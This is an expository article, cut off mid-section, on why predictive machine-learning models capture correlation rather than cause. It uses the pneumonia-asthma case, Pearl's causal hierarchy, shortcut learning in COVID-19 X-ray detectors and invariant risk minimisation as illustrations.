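# Correlation, causes and value judgements in machine learning, and whether causal discovery can make models explainable

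## What separates a prediction from a cause and from a value judgement?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program derives a rule from recorded examples instead of a programmer writing it by hand. In standard machine learning, an analyst fits a model, which is a formula with adjustable numbers, to past examples so that its average prediction error on similar examples is small. Fitting uses correlation, which here means any statistical dependence between variables, linear or not, whatever produces it. People who carry a cigarette lighter get lung cancer more often than people who do not, so a model can use carrying a lighter to predict lung cancer as readily as it uses smoking.

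A predictive model does not show which of its predictors cause the outcome. It also does not state the value judgements behind it, which are the views about what is good, acceptable or more important that people relied on when they chose what to predict and how bad each kind of error would be. Both omissions matter once somebody acts on the predictions, and both make the predictions harder to explain. Causal discovery, which means inferring from data which variables cause which, is one proposed remedy for the first omission. Research on pneumonia patients that began in the 1990s, and that one of the researchers resumed two decades later, gives an idea of what causal discovery would have to supply.

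### A rule about asthma

In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh studied whether computer models could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients need to be admitted to hospital. Patients at low risk of death could take antibiotics at home, where they would be more comfortable and their care would cost far less. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), a later study from the same group, put the average cost of inpatient care at 18 to 28 times that of outpatient care.

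Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight kinds of model for predicting whether a patient with pneumonia would die in hospital. They used the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died in hospital. Each record included 46 findings, such as age, asthma, blood tests and chest X-ray results. They fitted the models to 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The error rates of all eight were within one percentage point of each other.

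One of the eight methods was a program that produces if-then rules. The 1997 paper does not mention the rule that later made the project known. Rich Caruana, a computer scientist who worked on the project, recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) that the program produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The team asked the project's doctors about it. They considered asthma a serious risk factor, but thought the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals treat them as high-risk cases, often sending them straight to intensive care. On this account, the treatment worked so well that asthma patients died less often than other people with pneumonia.

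A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthma patients home without the care that kept their death rate down. The team could delete a bad rule from a list, but it could not inspect its neural network in the same way, because a neural network spreads what it has fitted over hundreds of numerical weights that have no individual meaning. The team assumed that the network had picked up the same pattern. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the network was the most accurate model and that the team knew ways to repair it for asthma. The team rejected it because it might contain other such patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women might also receive aggressive treatment and look safe in the data. The team chose logistic regression, a weighted sum of the findings, which also gave asthma a negative weight but let anybody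 see that weight and change it.

Caruana and colleagues then went back to the same records with a newer kind of model, which computes risk as a sum of separate terms:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, xⱼ is the patient's value on finding j, fⱼ is a curve that the fitting procedure shapes freely, and the last sum covers ten pairs of findings. The model ranked patients slightly better than the models it was compared with. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of those who died above those who survived, it scored 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma term was again negative. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain were also negative, which the 1990s project had missed. The authors suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains these as well.

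That explanation deserves some caution. The 2015 paper states the effect of intensive care as a fact, while in Caruana's later account the doctors say it is probably the explanation, and neither text reports a check against records of who received which treatment. The doctors' account also includes two reasons why asthma patients might die less often. Sending them home is dangerous if the reason is intensive care, but less so if the reason is that they come in early, with milder pneumonia. The death rate alone is compatible with either reason, or with both.

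### Three questions about one patient

Estimating how likely a patient is to die, given their record, is a prediction. The asthma rule worked well for this prediction in hospitals that kept treating patients as these hospitals did. Caruana points out that an insurance company, which has to set prices and put money aside, would do better with the asthma pattern left in the model.

The doctor at the admission desk needs something else, namely what would happen to the patient if the hospital sent her home. That is a question about an intervention: setting a variable to a value from outside, as opposed to observing that it has that value. The notation for it is do(X = x). The model estimates an average over the kinds of care that asthma patients in fact received,

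P(death | asthma) = Σ P(death | asthma, care = c) × P(care = c | asthma),

where the sum runs over the kinds of care c. The doctor needs P(death | asthma, do(care = home)). Some invented figures show how far apart the two can lie. Say that 95 of every 100 asthma patients go to intensive care, where 6% die, and that the other five go to an ordinary ward, where 20% die. The records then show a death rate of 6.7%, and a model that predicts 6.7% is correct. It would still be correct if 30% of the same patients would die at home. The weights in the average are the doctors' own habits, and those habits are what a hospital would change by following the model.

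The Pittsburgh records contained no patients treated at home, so they could not show a patient's risk of death there. Cooper and colleagues acknowledged this in 1997. They had to assume that patients with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, which is probably false for patients with asthma. A trial that randomly assigned patients to hospital or home would have measured the risk at home, but they rejected it as unethical because some severely ill patients would have been assigned to home treatment and fared worse. They proposed instead to give a randomly chosen group of doctors access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients.

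Now suppose the doctor knew that this patient's risk of death were 1% at home and 0.5% in hospital. No amount of data could settle whether the patient should have the bed, because the answer depends on how much a life weighs against the cost of a bed and against the other patients who could use it. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) reports that the clinicians on the project wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients whom a model called low-risk. Raising the penalty for wrongly calling a patient low-risk from 1 to 80 times the penalty for the opposite error reduced the share of patients in the low-risk group from 98.9% to 6.6%, although the patients and test results stayed the same.

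### Writing the causes down

Reasoning about an intervention requires stating what causes what. A causal graph is a diagram of these relationships. It has no cycles, and an arrow from A to B means that A causes B directly, not only through other variables in the graph. A simple graph for the pneumonia case could have four variables: asthma, the severity of the pneumonia, the patient's care, and death. Arrows run from asthma and severity to care, because doctors consider both when they decide on treatment. Arrows also run from asthma, severity and care to death.

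Severity is a confounder in this graph, meaning a common cause of two variables that makes them correlated even if neither causes the other. Severe pneumonia makes patients more likely to enter intensive care and more likely to die, so patients in intensive care may die more often than patients on the ward even if intensive care saves lives. Asthma is also a common cause of care and death, so anyone measuring the effect of care has to adjust for it.

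The link between asthma and survival has a different structure, though. It follows the arrows from asthma to care and from care to death. If the doctors were right, asthma lowered the death rate in these hospitals because the treatment it led to reduced the risk by more than asthma directly raised it. The rule reflected the sum of these two effects. It would mislead a hospital that stopped giving asthma patients this treatment and expected the sum to stay the same.

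A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, giving its value from its direct causes and independent noise, where the noise stands for everything that the graph leaves out. Two of the equations here would be:

care = f(asthma, severity, noise₁)

death = g(asthma, severity, care, noise₂)

An intervention replaces an equation. To work out the effect of do(care = home), we replace the first equation with "care = home" and leave the second unchanged. The same equations define counterfactuals, which describe what would have happened in a given case if something had been different. For example, to work out what would have happened at home to a woman with asthma who went to intensive care and survived, we use what did happen to her to narrow down her noise values, set care to "home", and recompute the outcome with the same noise values.

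The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges questions of these kinds in three levels, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining.

| Level | Question from the pneumonia case | What an answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing (association) | What share of the asthma patients in these hospitals died? | Records |
| Doing (intervention) | What share would die if hospitals sent asthma patients home? | An experiment, or records together with sufficient causal assumptions |
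| Imagining (counterfactual) | Would this patient, who survived intensive care, have died at home? | A structural causal model, or assumptions of similar strength |

Someone who can answer questions on a higher level can also answer those below it, but data from one level are usually not enough to answer questions on the next. Standard machine learning works on the level of seeing. The question about the bed is on none of the three levels, because even a complete structural causal model would only show what follows from each choice.

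In 1997, Cooper and colleagues compared eight methods, two of which came from causal discovery, and used those two only to predict deaths. Several causal graphs can fit the same data equally well. Cooper and colleagues remark that it makes no difference which of these graphs is used to predict who dies, and they distinguish this task from predicting the effects of different treatments.

### Two meanings of "explain"

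"Explainable" can mean explaining the model, which is saying why it gave a certain output, or explaining the world, which is saying why the event it predicts happens.

The 2015 pneumonia model meets the first demand about as fully as a model can. Its output is a sum, so a doctor can list the terms for any patient and see what each one contributed. For example, a fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point to the log-odds of death, which more than doubles the odds. But Caruana and colleagues warn against a causal reading. They write that the models "accurately explain the predictions they make" but are still based on correlation. If an analyst added or removed some findings and refitted the model, the curves for the remaining findings would shift, even though the actual effect of a fever on a patient would stay the same.

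The model in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* lowers the predicted risk for patients whose blood urea nitrogen (a measure of kidney function) was not measured, presumably because doctors skip the test when a patient looks healthy. This fully describes the model's arithmetic, but it is no reason to stop testing. Predicted risk also jumps at about age 67 and again at about 86, which is harder to interpret. The paper suggests that retirement and a change of health insurance might explain the first jump, and that doctors might treat people over 85 differently, though the second jump may be an artefact of the fitting. These questions could be raised because the model is readable, but they can't be answered from the model, just as the Pittsburgh team could not have learned about intensive care from the rule program and learned about it from doctors instead.

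Repairing the asthma term also depended on outside knowledge. Caruana and colleagues propose either deleting the term or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), a paper on editing models by hand, describes a later pneumonia model with the same pattern. It deletes the term, which leaves asthma patients at average risk, and calls this edit conservative because one could argue that their risk should be above average. Records of hospital patients cannot show how far above average it should be, so an expert who redraws the curve has to get that amount from another source.

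## Why does training for prediction not reveal causes?

A model can give asthma a negative weight even when training works correctly. In the Pittsburgh records, the asthma pattern helps to predict who dies, and standard machine learning keeps whatever helps to predict because the fitting procedure minimises prediction error.

### What a low average error favours

An analyst has n records, each with features xᵢ and an outcome yᵢ. From a large family of formulas she chooses the f with the smallest average loss, where the loss measures how far a prediction is from the recorded outcome. A common choice is the squared error:

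average loss = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

With enough records, this comes close to the average over the whole population, written E. Among cases that share the same features x, the expected loss has two parts:

E[(Y − f(x))² | X = x] = Var(Y | X = x) + (E[Y | X = x] − f(x))²

The variance is the spread of outcomes among cases with the same features, and no choice of f changes it. The other part is zero when f(x) = E[Y | X = x], so the best prediction is the average outcome of the cases with features x. If the outcome is 1 for death and 0 for survival, this average is the death rate among patients with those features. Other losses give other summaries, such as the median for absolute error, but these also only summarise the outcomes of cases with the same features.

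Now suppose the analyst can add another feature, W. The smallest loss she can reach falls by

E[(E[Y | X, W] − E[Y | X])²]

This is positive whenever knowing W changes the expected outcome for some cases, whether W is a cause of the outcome, one of its effects, or a variable that shares a cause with it.

In feature selection, the task of deciding which columns of a dataset a model needs, the features that stay useful once the model has all the others are called the Markov blanket of the outcome. This is the smallest set of variables that makes the rest unnecessary for predicting it. In an example from *A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection* (Yu, Liu and Li, 2018), the blanket of lung cancer contains two direct causes (smoking and genetics), two direct effects (coughing and fatigue), and allergy, which is another cause of coughing. Describing the blanket in these causal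 terms requires faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data reflects the causal graph and none comes from effects that cancel out.

Allergy can help predict lung cancer in patients who cough, even though it neither causes the cancer nor results from it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of a clinic's patients have lung cancer, that 30% have an allergy independently of this, and that patients cough exactly when they have at least one of the two. Of the patients who cough, 27% have lung cancer. The share is 100% among those without an allergy and 10% among those with one. A good predictive model will therefore use allergy, but treating allergies would not prevent lung cancer.

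Some feature-selection methods are designed to find the causal structure around the outcome, while others only rank features by how informative they are. Yu and colleagues show that both kinds aim to find the same set of features, the Markov blanket. *Markov Blanket Discovery using Minimum Message Length* (2021) points out that knowing which features are in the blanket is not enough to know how they are connected to the outcome.

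Real datasets rarely contain the whole Markov blanket, so proxies for the missing variables can improve predictions. For example, knowing that someone carries a lighter helps predict lung cancer only when the records omit smoking. According to the doctors' explanation, asthma was partly a proxy for intensive care in the pneumonia data.

### Three causal models for the same data

Two variables are enough to show what the data leave open. Let X = 1 mean that a person sleeps badly and Y = 1 that the person is depressed. Suppose that half of a population sleeps badly, and that 80% of bad sleepers and 20% of good sleepers are depressed. At least three causal models produce exactly these figures:

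- **Poor sleep causes depression.** Chance decides who sleeps badly. Bad sleepers then become depressed in 80% of cases and good sleepers in 20%.
- **Depression causes poor sleep.** Chance decides who is depressed, which is again half of the population. Of the depressed, 80% sleep badly, and of the others 20%.
- **A hidden cause produces both.** Half of the population has chronic pain, which nobody recorded. Everyone in pain sleeps badly and everyone else sleeps well. Pain leads to depression in 80% of cases, and 20% of people without pain are depressed anyway.

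If poor sleep causes depression, intervening on sleep changes how many people are depressed. In the other two models, the equation for depression does not contain sleep, so half the population stays depressed whatever happens to their sleep.

| Model | Depressed among bad sleepers (observed) | Depressed if everyone slept badly, do(X = 1) | Depressed if everyone slept well, do(X = 0) | Bad sleepers if everyone were depressed, do(Y = 1) |
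|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor sleep causes depression | 80% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Depression causes poor sleep | 80% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Hidden cause | 80% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A perfect cure for insomnia would cut depression from 50% to 20% if the first row is true, and would do nothing for depression otherwise. A program that predicts depression from sleep would make the same predictions under all three models, with the same average loss and the same score on new test cases. More records of the same kind would not help distinguish the models, because they would only give more exact values for the shares of people in the four combinations of sleep and depression (40%, 10%, 10% and 40%), which are the same in all three.

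The records still limit the share of depressed people under do(X = 1) to between 40% and 90%. Half of the population already sleeps badly, so forcing them to do so would change nothing for them, and they contribute 40 percentage points. The records contain no evidence of how the other half would fare if they slept badly, because nobody saw them do so. They could contribute anything from 0 to 50 points. Without further assumptions, more observations cannot narrow this range.

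### The asthma pattern in numbers

The same arithmetic can reverse a conclusion. The figures below are again invented, and they differ from those in the previous section because they also cover patients without asthma.

| | With asthma | Without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Share who get intensive care | 90% | 20% |
| Death rate with intensive care | 4% | 3% |
| Death rate without intensive care | 20% | 12% |
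| Observed death rate | 5.6% | 10.2% |
| Death rate if the hospital withholds intensive care | 20% | 12% |

Averaged over the care that patients received, the observed death rate is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20% = 5.6% for patients with asthma and 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 12% = 10.2% for the others. In this example asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous under either kind of care, yet patients with asthma die about half as often. A model with the lowest possible loss has to predict 5.6% and 10.2%, so the group with the greater need for intensive care appears to be at lower risk.

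The last row of the table assumes no further confounder, so that patients who did not get intensive care were otherwise like those who did. This is doubtful, because doctors also look at how severe the pneumonia is. The 20% for asthma patients comes from the one in ten who stayed out of intensive care. If doctors kept them out because their pneumonia was mild, the other nine in ten might have died at a rate of, say, 40% without intensive care, and the correct figure would be 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 40% = 38%. If the analyst assumes nothing about the other nine in ten, the figure could be anywhere from 2% to 92%.

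Data from other hospitals may not show why death rates among asthma patients differ. Suppose a second hospital gives intensive care to only half of its asthma patients, and death rates under each kind of care are the same as in the first. Then 12% of its asthma patients would die. An analyst who saw only the two rates, 5.6% and 12%, would know that the asthma pattern is not stable, but could not tell whether the difference came from the care or from the second hospital having sicker patients.

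*The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for health records in general. A record contains a laboratory value only because somebody ordered the test. In earlier work cited in the paper, the presence and timing of an order predicted three-year survival for most common tests, whatever the result. Comparing hospitals is one way to try to separate the patients' biology from the doctors' habits, since biology should be the same everywhere. The paper proves that this comparison can count against a set of assumptions taken together but cannot establish that the biology is the same. Whenever a model with the same biology at every hospital fails the comparison, another model with different biology produces identical records. In the paper's worked example, death rates for patients with the same summarised record differ by 9.6 percentage points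 between hospitals, although the biology is identical.

They propose collecting different data. Testing every patient removes the doctors' choice of whom to test. The question about biology can then be answered if, for example, one test captures everything in the patient's condition that matters for the outcome and all hospitals perform it the same way. This condition is hard to meet, and a better algorithm for the existing records would not meet it, because it depends on what hospitals measure.

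### The causal hierarchy theorem

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that these small examples are typical. Its causal hierarchy theorem concerns Pearl's three levels of seeing, doing and imagining. Suppose that a researcher knows everything about the true structural causal model on one level, for instance every probability that could ever appear in observational records. This knowledge fixes everything on a higher level only if every model that agrees with the true one on the lower level also agrees with it on the higher one. The higher level then "collapses" to the lower one, and by the theorem this almost never happens.

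"Almost never" here means that the models for which a collapse occurs have measure zero. If somebody drew a structural causal model at random from any smooth probability distribution over such models, the probability of drawing an exception would be zero. Exceptions can still exist, just as a random number between 0 and 1 can be exactly one half. Bareinboim and colleagues give one in which a fair coin determines X and Y always copies X. In this system, the observational and experimental facts are enough to answer every counterfactual question.

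The qualification "almost" is needed only for the step from doing to imagining. The step from seeing to doing has no exceptions, because for every model there is another with the same observational data but different effects of interventions. If the variables depend on each other, a single hidden cause can produce the whole pattern in the second model, as chronic pain did above. If they are independent, the second model can include an effect that the data do not show, so a lack of correlation does not rule out an effect. In an example from the 2020 work, half of the patients take a treatment, half recover, and the two are uncorrelated. The treatment may be useless, or it may be that a quarter of all patients would recover only with the treatment and none of them took it. In that case, treating everybody would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

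A related example shows why experiments may not settle counterfactuals. In a randomised trial, half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated patients. The treatment may do nothing to anyone, or it may save every patient who would otherwise have died and kill every patient who would otherwise have recovered. A treated patient who died would have died anyway in the first case, but would have survived without the treatment in the second.

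A neural network cannot get around the theorem by being large enough to approximate practically any function. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) constructed a class of neural networks in which every structural causal model has an equivalent on all three levels. The class therefore always contains the right network, but it also contains many others that fit the observational data equally well and predict different effects, so there is no reason to expect training on these data to produce the right one. Xia and colleagues prove that the hierarchy theorem applies to their networks too, and conclude that causal inference with them needs assumptions about the causal structure.

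One objection to the theorem is that whether the exceptions have measure zero depends on the measure chosen for the space of models. Real systems are not random draws from a smooth distribution, and the exceptions might be common among them. Ibeling and Icard (2021), who also worked on the 2020 result, address this objection in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*. They prove a version of the theorem that uses no probability measure on the models, in which the exceptions form a "meagre" set, meaning one that is small in a topological sense. This version also implies that statistical data could never verify an assumption strong enough to let researchers generally infer counterfactuals from experiments. This holds even when the order in time of all the variables is known.

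The theorem shows that observational data are insufficient for causal inference without assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues warn in a footnote against reading it as proof that causal inference from such data is impossible. The theorem concerns all the facts on a level taken together, so some causal questions may still have an answer, or at least a range such as the 40% to 90% above. It also does not establish how far a correlation will be from the effect in a particular case, and in the model where poor sleep causes depression, the observed 80% is exactly right.

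### When predictions do answer causal questions

The argument so far applies to observational data, where researchers record X without controlling it. If a researcher instead assigns X by a coin toss, the toss replaces the equation for X, so nothing that influences Y can also influence X. E[Y | X = x] then equals E[Y | do(X = x)], and a model trained with the same squared loss learns the effect of X rather than just a correlation. In the sleep example, a trial that randomised sleep would show depression rates of 80% and 20% if poor sleep causes depression, and 50% in both groups otherwise. A researcher would have to intervene on depression as well to distinguish the two remaining models. Randomising a variable reveals only that variable's effect. A model trained on data from a trial that randomised intensive care could learn the effect of intensive care, but its weight for asthma would still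 reflect whatever else distinguishes people with asthma.

Systems that learn by acting collect data of this kind themselves. Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards, on the level of doing. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) uses multi-armed bandits as its example of doing. These programs repeatedly choose among a few options and record the reward from each choice. Because the program makes the choices itself, a doctor's habits do not influence which option is chosen.

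*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that an agent whose decisions stay close to optimal under a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. If the agent always decides optimally, the model is exact. This is compatible with the hierarchy theorem, because doing well under many such changes is a much stronger requirement than doing well on average on similar examples. The result gives no reason to expect that fitting a model to a hospital's records will produce such an agent.

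Learning from records and learning by acting overlap somewhat. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) reports that an agent trained only on recorded examples can learn a strategy for experimenting and use it later, when it is able to act. The agent then gets its causal knowledge from those later experiments. The paper also cautions that confounding remains a problem for passive learners.

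The remaining route uses observational records together with a causal graph that the analyst already knows. If the graph contains every common cause and the records include all of these variables, the effect of X on Y follows from the back-door formula:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

The back-door formula sums over the values z of the adjustment variables Z, which can be all the variables that X does not affect. It is named after paths between X and Y that begin with an arrow into X, such as care ← asthma → death. These paths create a correlation between X and Y that is not an effect of X. Ordinary prediction uses the same sum, but weights each z by its share among cases with X = x, P(Z = z | X = x), instead of its share in the whole population, P(Z = z).

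For the pneumonia figures, suppose that 10% of patients have asthma and that asthma is the only common cause of care and death. Then

P(death | do(no intensive care)) = 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 12% = 12.8%

P(death | do(intensive care)) = 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 3% = 3.1%

In the raw records, 12.1% of patients without intensive care die, compared with 3.3% of patients with it. This difference of 8.8 percentage points understates the benefit, which is 9.7 points, because a third of the patients in intensive care have asthma, compared with about 1% of the rest. A doctor treating a patient with asthma doesn't need to average over asthma, so the formula reduces to the 20% in the table.

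Adjustment can also reverse a finding. In another invented example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, and 32% of those who do not. The drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and harms everybody else. Doctors mostly prescribe it to patients with high blood pressure, which in this example occurs only in resistant people. Adjusting for blood pressure shows that 25% would survive if everyone took the drug and 40% if no one did.

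The graph has to come from outside the records, and it determines which adjustment is correct. Someone who wants the total effect of asthma on death must not adjust for care, because asthma affects death partly through care. Even a correct graph may not be enough if it contains an unmeasured confounder. Bareinboim and colleagues construct two models that generate identical records and share the same graph, in which X causes Y and a hidden variable causes both. P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 5/8 in one model and 1/4 in the other.

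Assumptions about the form of the equations can sometimes replace a known graph. Ibeling and Icard mention that observational data alone determine the whole model if all effects are linear, the noise is not normally distributed, and there are no hidden confounders. Under these assumptions, an analyst can learn the direction of the graph's arrows from the data, but justifying the assumptions requires knowledge of the system.

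## When do non-causal correlations do harm, and do causal features predict better?

A non-causal correlation does not harm prediction if it stays the same wherever people use the model and nobody intervenes to change the model's inputs. For example, an insurer could rely on the asthma pattern as long as the Pittsburgh hospitals kept treating asthma patients the same way.

Non-causal correlations start to do harm when conditions change. In the previous section's example, the second invented hospital gave fewer of its asthma patients intensive care than the first. A model fitted to the first hospital would predict fewer than half of the deaths among asthma patients in the second.

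People can also adapt to a model. If a life insurer charged more for carrying a cigarette lighter, smokers would leave their lighters at home, and carrying one would soon predict very little. If it charged more for smoking, people who quit would lower both their premium and their risk.

Decisions based on a model can also change its inputs. The pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues predicts a lower risk when blood urea nitrogen has not been measured. If a hospital stopped measuring it in patients with a low predicted risk, their predicted risk would fall further while their health stayed the same.

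### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. In a standard test, the analyst splits one dataset at random, fits the model to one part and tests it on the other. A feature that happens to correlate with the right answer across the dataset therefore helps in both parts.

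Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing when position was no longer correlated with shape, because it had learned to classify the objects by position. At least three rules fit the training pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The training data do not determine which of these rules people want.

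Shortcuts differ from non-causal features. Whether a feature causes the outcome depends on how the world works, but whether it is a shortcut also depends on what people intended the model to do, which Geirhos and colleagues concede is "in the eye of the beholder". Symptoms are effects of an illness, and a doctor is supposed to use them to diagnose it. A network that recognises cows by the grass around them is taking a shortcut, and it fails when the cow is on a beach. Collecting more photographs does not necessarily solve this problem, because most photographs of cows show grass.

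### Detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many research groups reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt a typical network and examined what it had learned.

Their first dataset imitated the ones that earlier groups had used. It combined 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, collected from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 X-rays of other patients from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The second dataset, which was meant to be better, contained 1,596 X-rays of COVID-19 patients and 96,270 of other patients, all from the Valencia region of Spain. However, the images without COVID-19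 came from one hospital and an earlier collection.

The networks did well on new images from the dataset they were trained on. But networks trained on the first dataset lost half of their predictive performance when tested on the second. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the other dataset, so collecting images from one region had not been enough to prevent the drop.

The researchers considered other explanations for this drop. It also occurred with simpler models, so network size was not the reason. The two datasets might also have differed in what counted as COVID-19, since images in publications probably show clearer signs of the disease. But the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

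The researchers used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel of an image contributes to the model's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, the outline of the heart, and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. The researchers then trained a second kind of network to make images without COVID-19 look like images with it, and the reverse. This network changed the lungs in medically plausible ways, but it also added and removed the letters and altered the borders of the images.

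Saliency maps can mislead, so the researchers also edited images by hand. Swapping the side markers between one positive and one negative image raised the log-odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. It lowered the log-odds for the positive image by 5.63. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly smaller effects. In another image, moving the shoulders to the upper corners raised the log-odds by 6.57, because the COVID-19 patients in the training data tended to be positioned that way. Because the researchers changed the input and observed the output, these results show what affects the model's predictions and not just what correlates with them, though only for individual images.

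A test at another hospital may not reveal every shortcut. The networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from elsewhere. If either is correlated with COVID-19 in both datasets, a network can use it to perform well on both. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of the disease.

According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the researchers audited hundreds of models and found that collecting better data mattered far more than changing the design of the network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* supports this, finding that image sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in a popular dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three assembled by medical professionals.

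Shortcuts also appear in more recent systems. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) increased the strength of the link between colour and vehicle type in an object detector's training images from 0.75 to 0.9. The detector's accuracy for trucks rose by 4.2%, but it fell by 21% on test images without the link. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) found that models meant to rate answers about images had learned to rate the text while neglecting the image. A different training method raised their average accuracy in six unfamiliar settings from 68.1% to 78.5%.

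Large general-purpose models often do well on kinds of images that are meant to be new to them. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) cites a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that this success is often illusory because similar images were already in the training data. These studies concern particular tasks and do not establish how often the largest current models take shortcuts in general.

### Relations that hold across environments

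One proposed remedy is to look for relations that stay the same when conditions change. The two invented hospitals had different death rates among asthma patients, but in both the rate was 4% for those in intensive care and 20% for the others. The hospitals differed only in who received intensive care, which does not affect how care and asthma influence death.

The same holds for any structural causal model. If a set of features contains all direct causes of an outcome Y and there is no hidden confounder, the distribution of Y given these features stays the same under every change that leaves the equation for Y alone. Researchers call each set of conditions, such as a hospital or a year, an environment.

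Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use this to search for causes. For each set S of features, their method tests whether

P(Y | X_S) is the same in every environment,

where X_S are the features in S. It keeps all the sets that pass. The set of true causes will be among them with high probability, so a feature that belongs to every passing set is very likely a cause.

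The method is conservative and may select no features. If the overall death rate were the same in every hospital, the empty set would pass, so no feature would belong to every passing set. Searching all sets is also slow, since 25 features have more than 33 million subsets. Images may have no suitable features to choose from, because a single pixel has no fixed meaning.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), by Arjovsky and colleagues, therefore has the model construct its own features. A function Φ turns the input into a representation, and a second function w turns this representation into a prediction. If Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, the objective is to

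minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ)

such that, in every training environment, no other w would do better with the same Φ.

Without this condition, the objective is ordinary training on the pooled data, or empirical risk minimisation. The condition is meant to exclude features whose relation to the outcome varies between environments. If colour goes with the right answer in 90% of cases in one environment and 70% in another, the best way to use colour differs between the two, so Φ has to discard it.

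*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a label that depends on shape, with a colour that matches the label in 98% of training cases but only 2% of test cases. An ordinarily trained model was close to 99% accurate in training and 14% accurate in the test, while a model restricted to shape stayed near 85% in both. This suggests what invariant risk minimisation could achieve, but the researchers knew in advance that shape was the right feature, whereas invariant risk minimisation has to find this out from the data.

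According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), the method's main guarantee applies to linear functions and requires sufficiently diverse training environments. An invented example shows what can happen otherwise. Suppose two labels are equally common, and there are two misleading cues that are independent of each other once the label is known. In one environment, the first cue agrees with the label in 90% of cases and the second in 80%. In the other, the figures are swapped. Each cue's reliability changes between environments, but the relationship between the label and the number of cues pointing to it stays the same. A model that counts the cues, and guesses when they disagree, is right in 85% of cases in both environments and meets the condition exactly. In a new environment where each cue agrees with the label in only 20% of cases, the model is also right in only 20%.

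*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2020) identified major failures of the method, and other researchers responded with modified versions. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that the version people use in practice can miss the intended invariance even in very simple problems, and then do worse than ordinary training in new environments.

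Tests on real images have been disappointing as well. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on invariant risk minimisation, compared it with many other methods on image datasets and found that no method systematically outperformed ordinary training, according to *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024). *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports a similar result. Models had to classify, for example, sketches after training on photographs, paintings and cartoons. On three collections of images, the average accuracy of invariant risk minimisation was within 0.4 percentage points of ordinary training. The paper also reports average gains of 2 to 4 points for a causal method it proposes, but these figures come from the method's developers.

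### Causal features against all features

Nastl and Hardt tested the underlying idea more directly. They took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and they chose the causal features by hand with the help of existing research. Each dataset covered several domains, such as places or groups of people, so they could train a model in some domains and test it in another.

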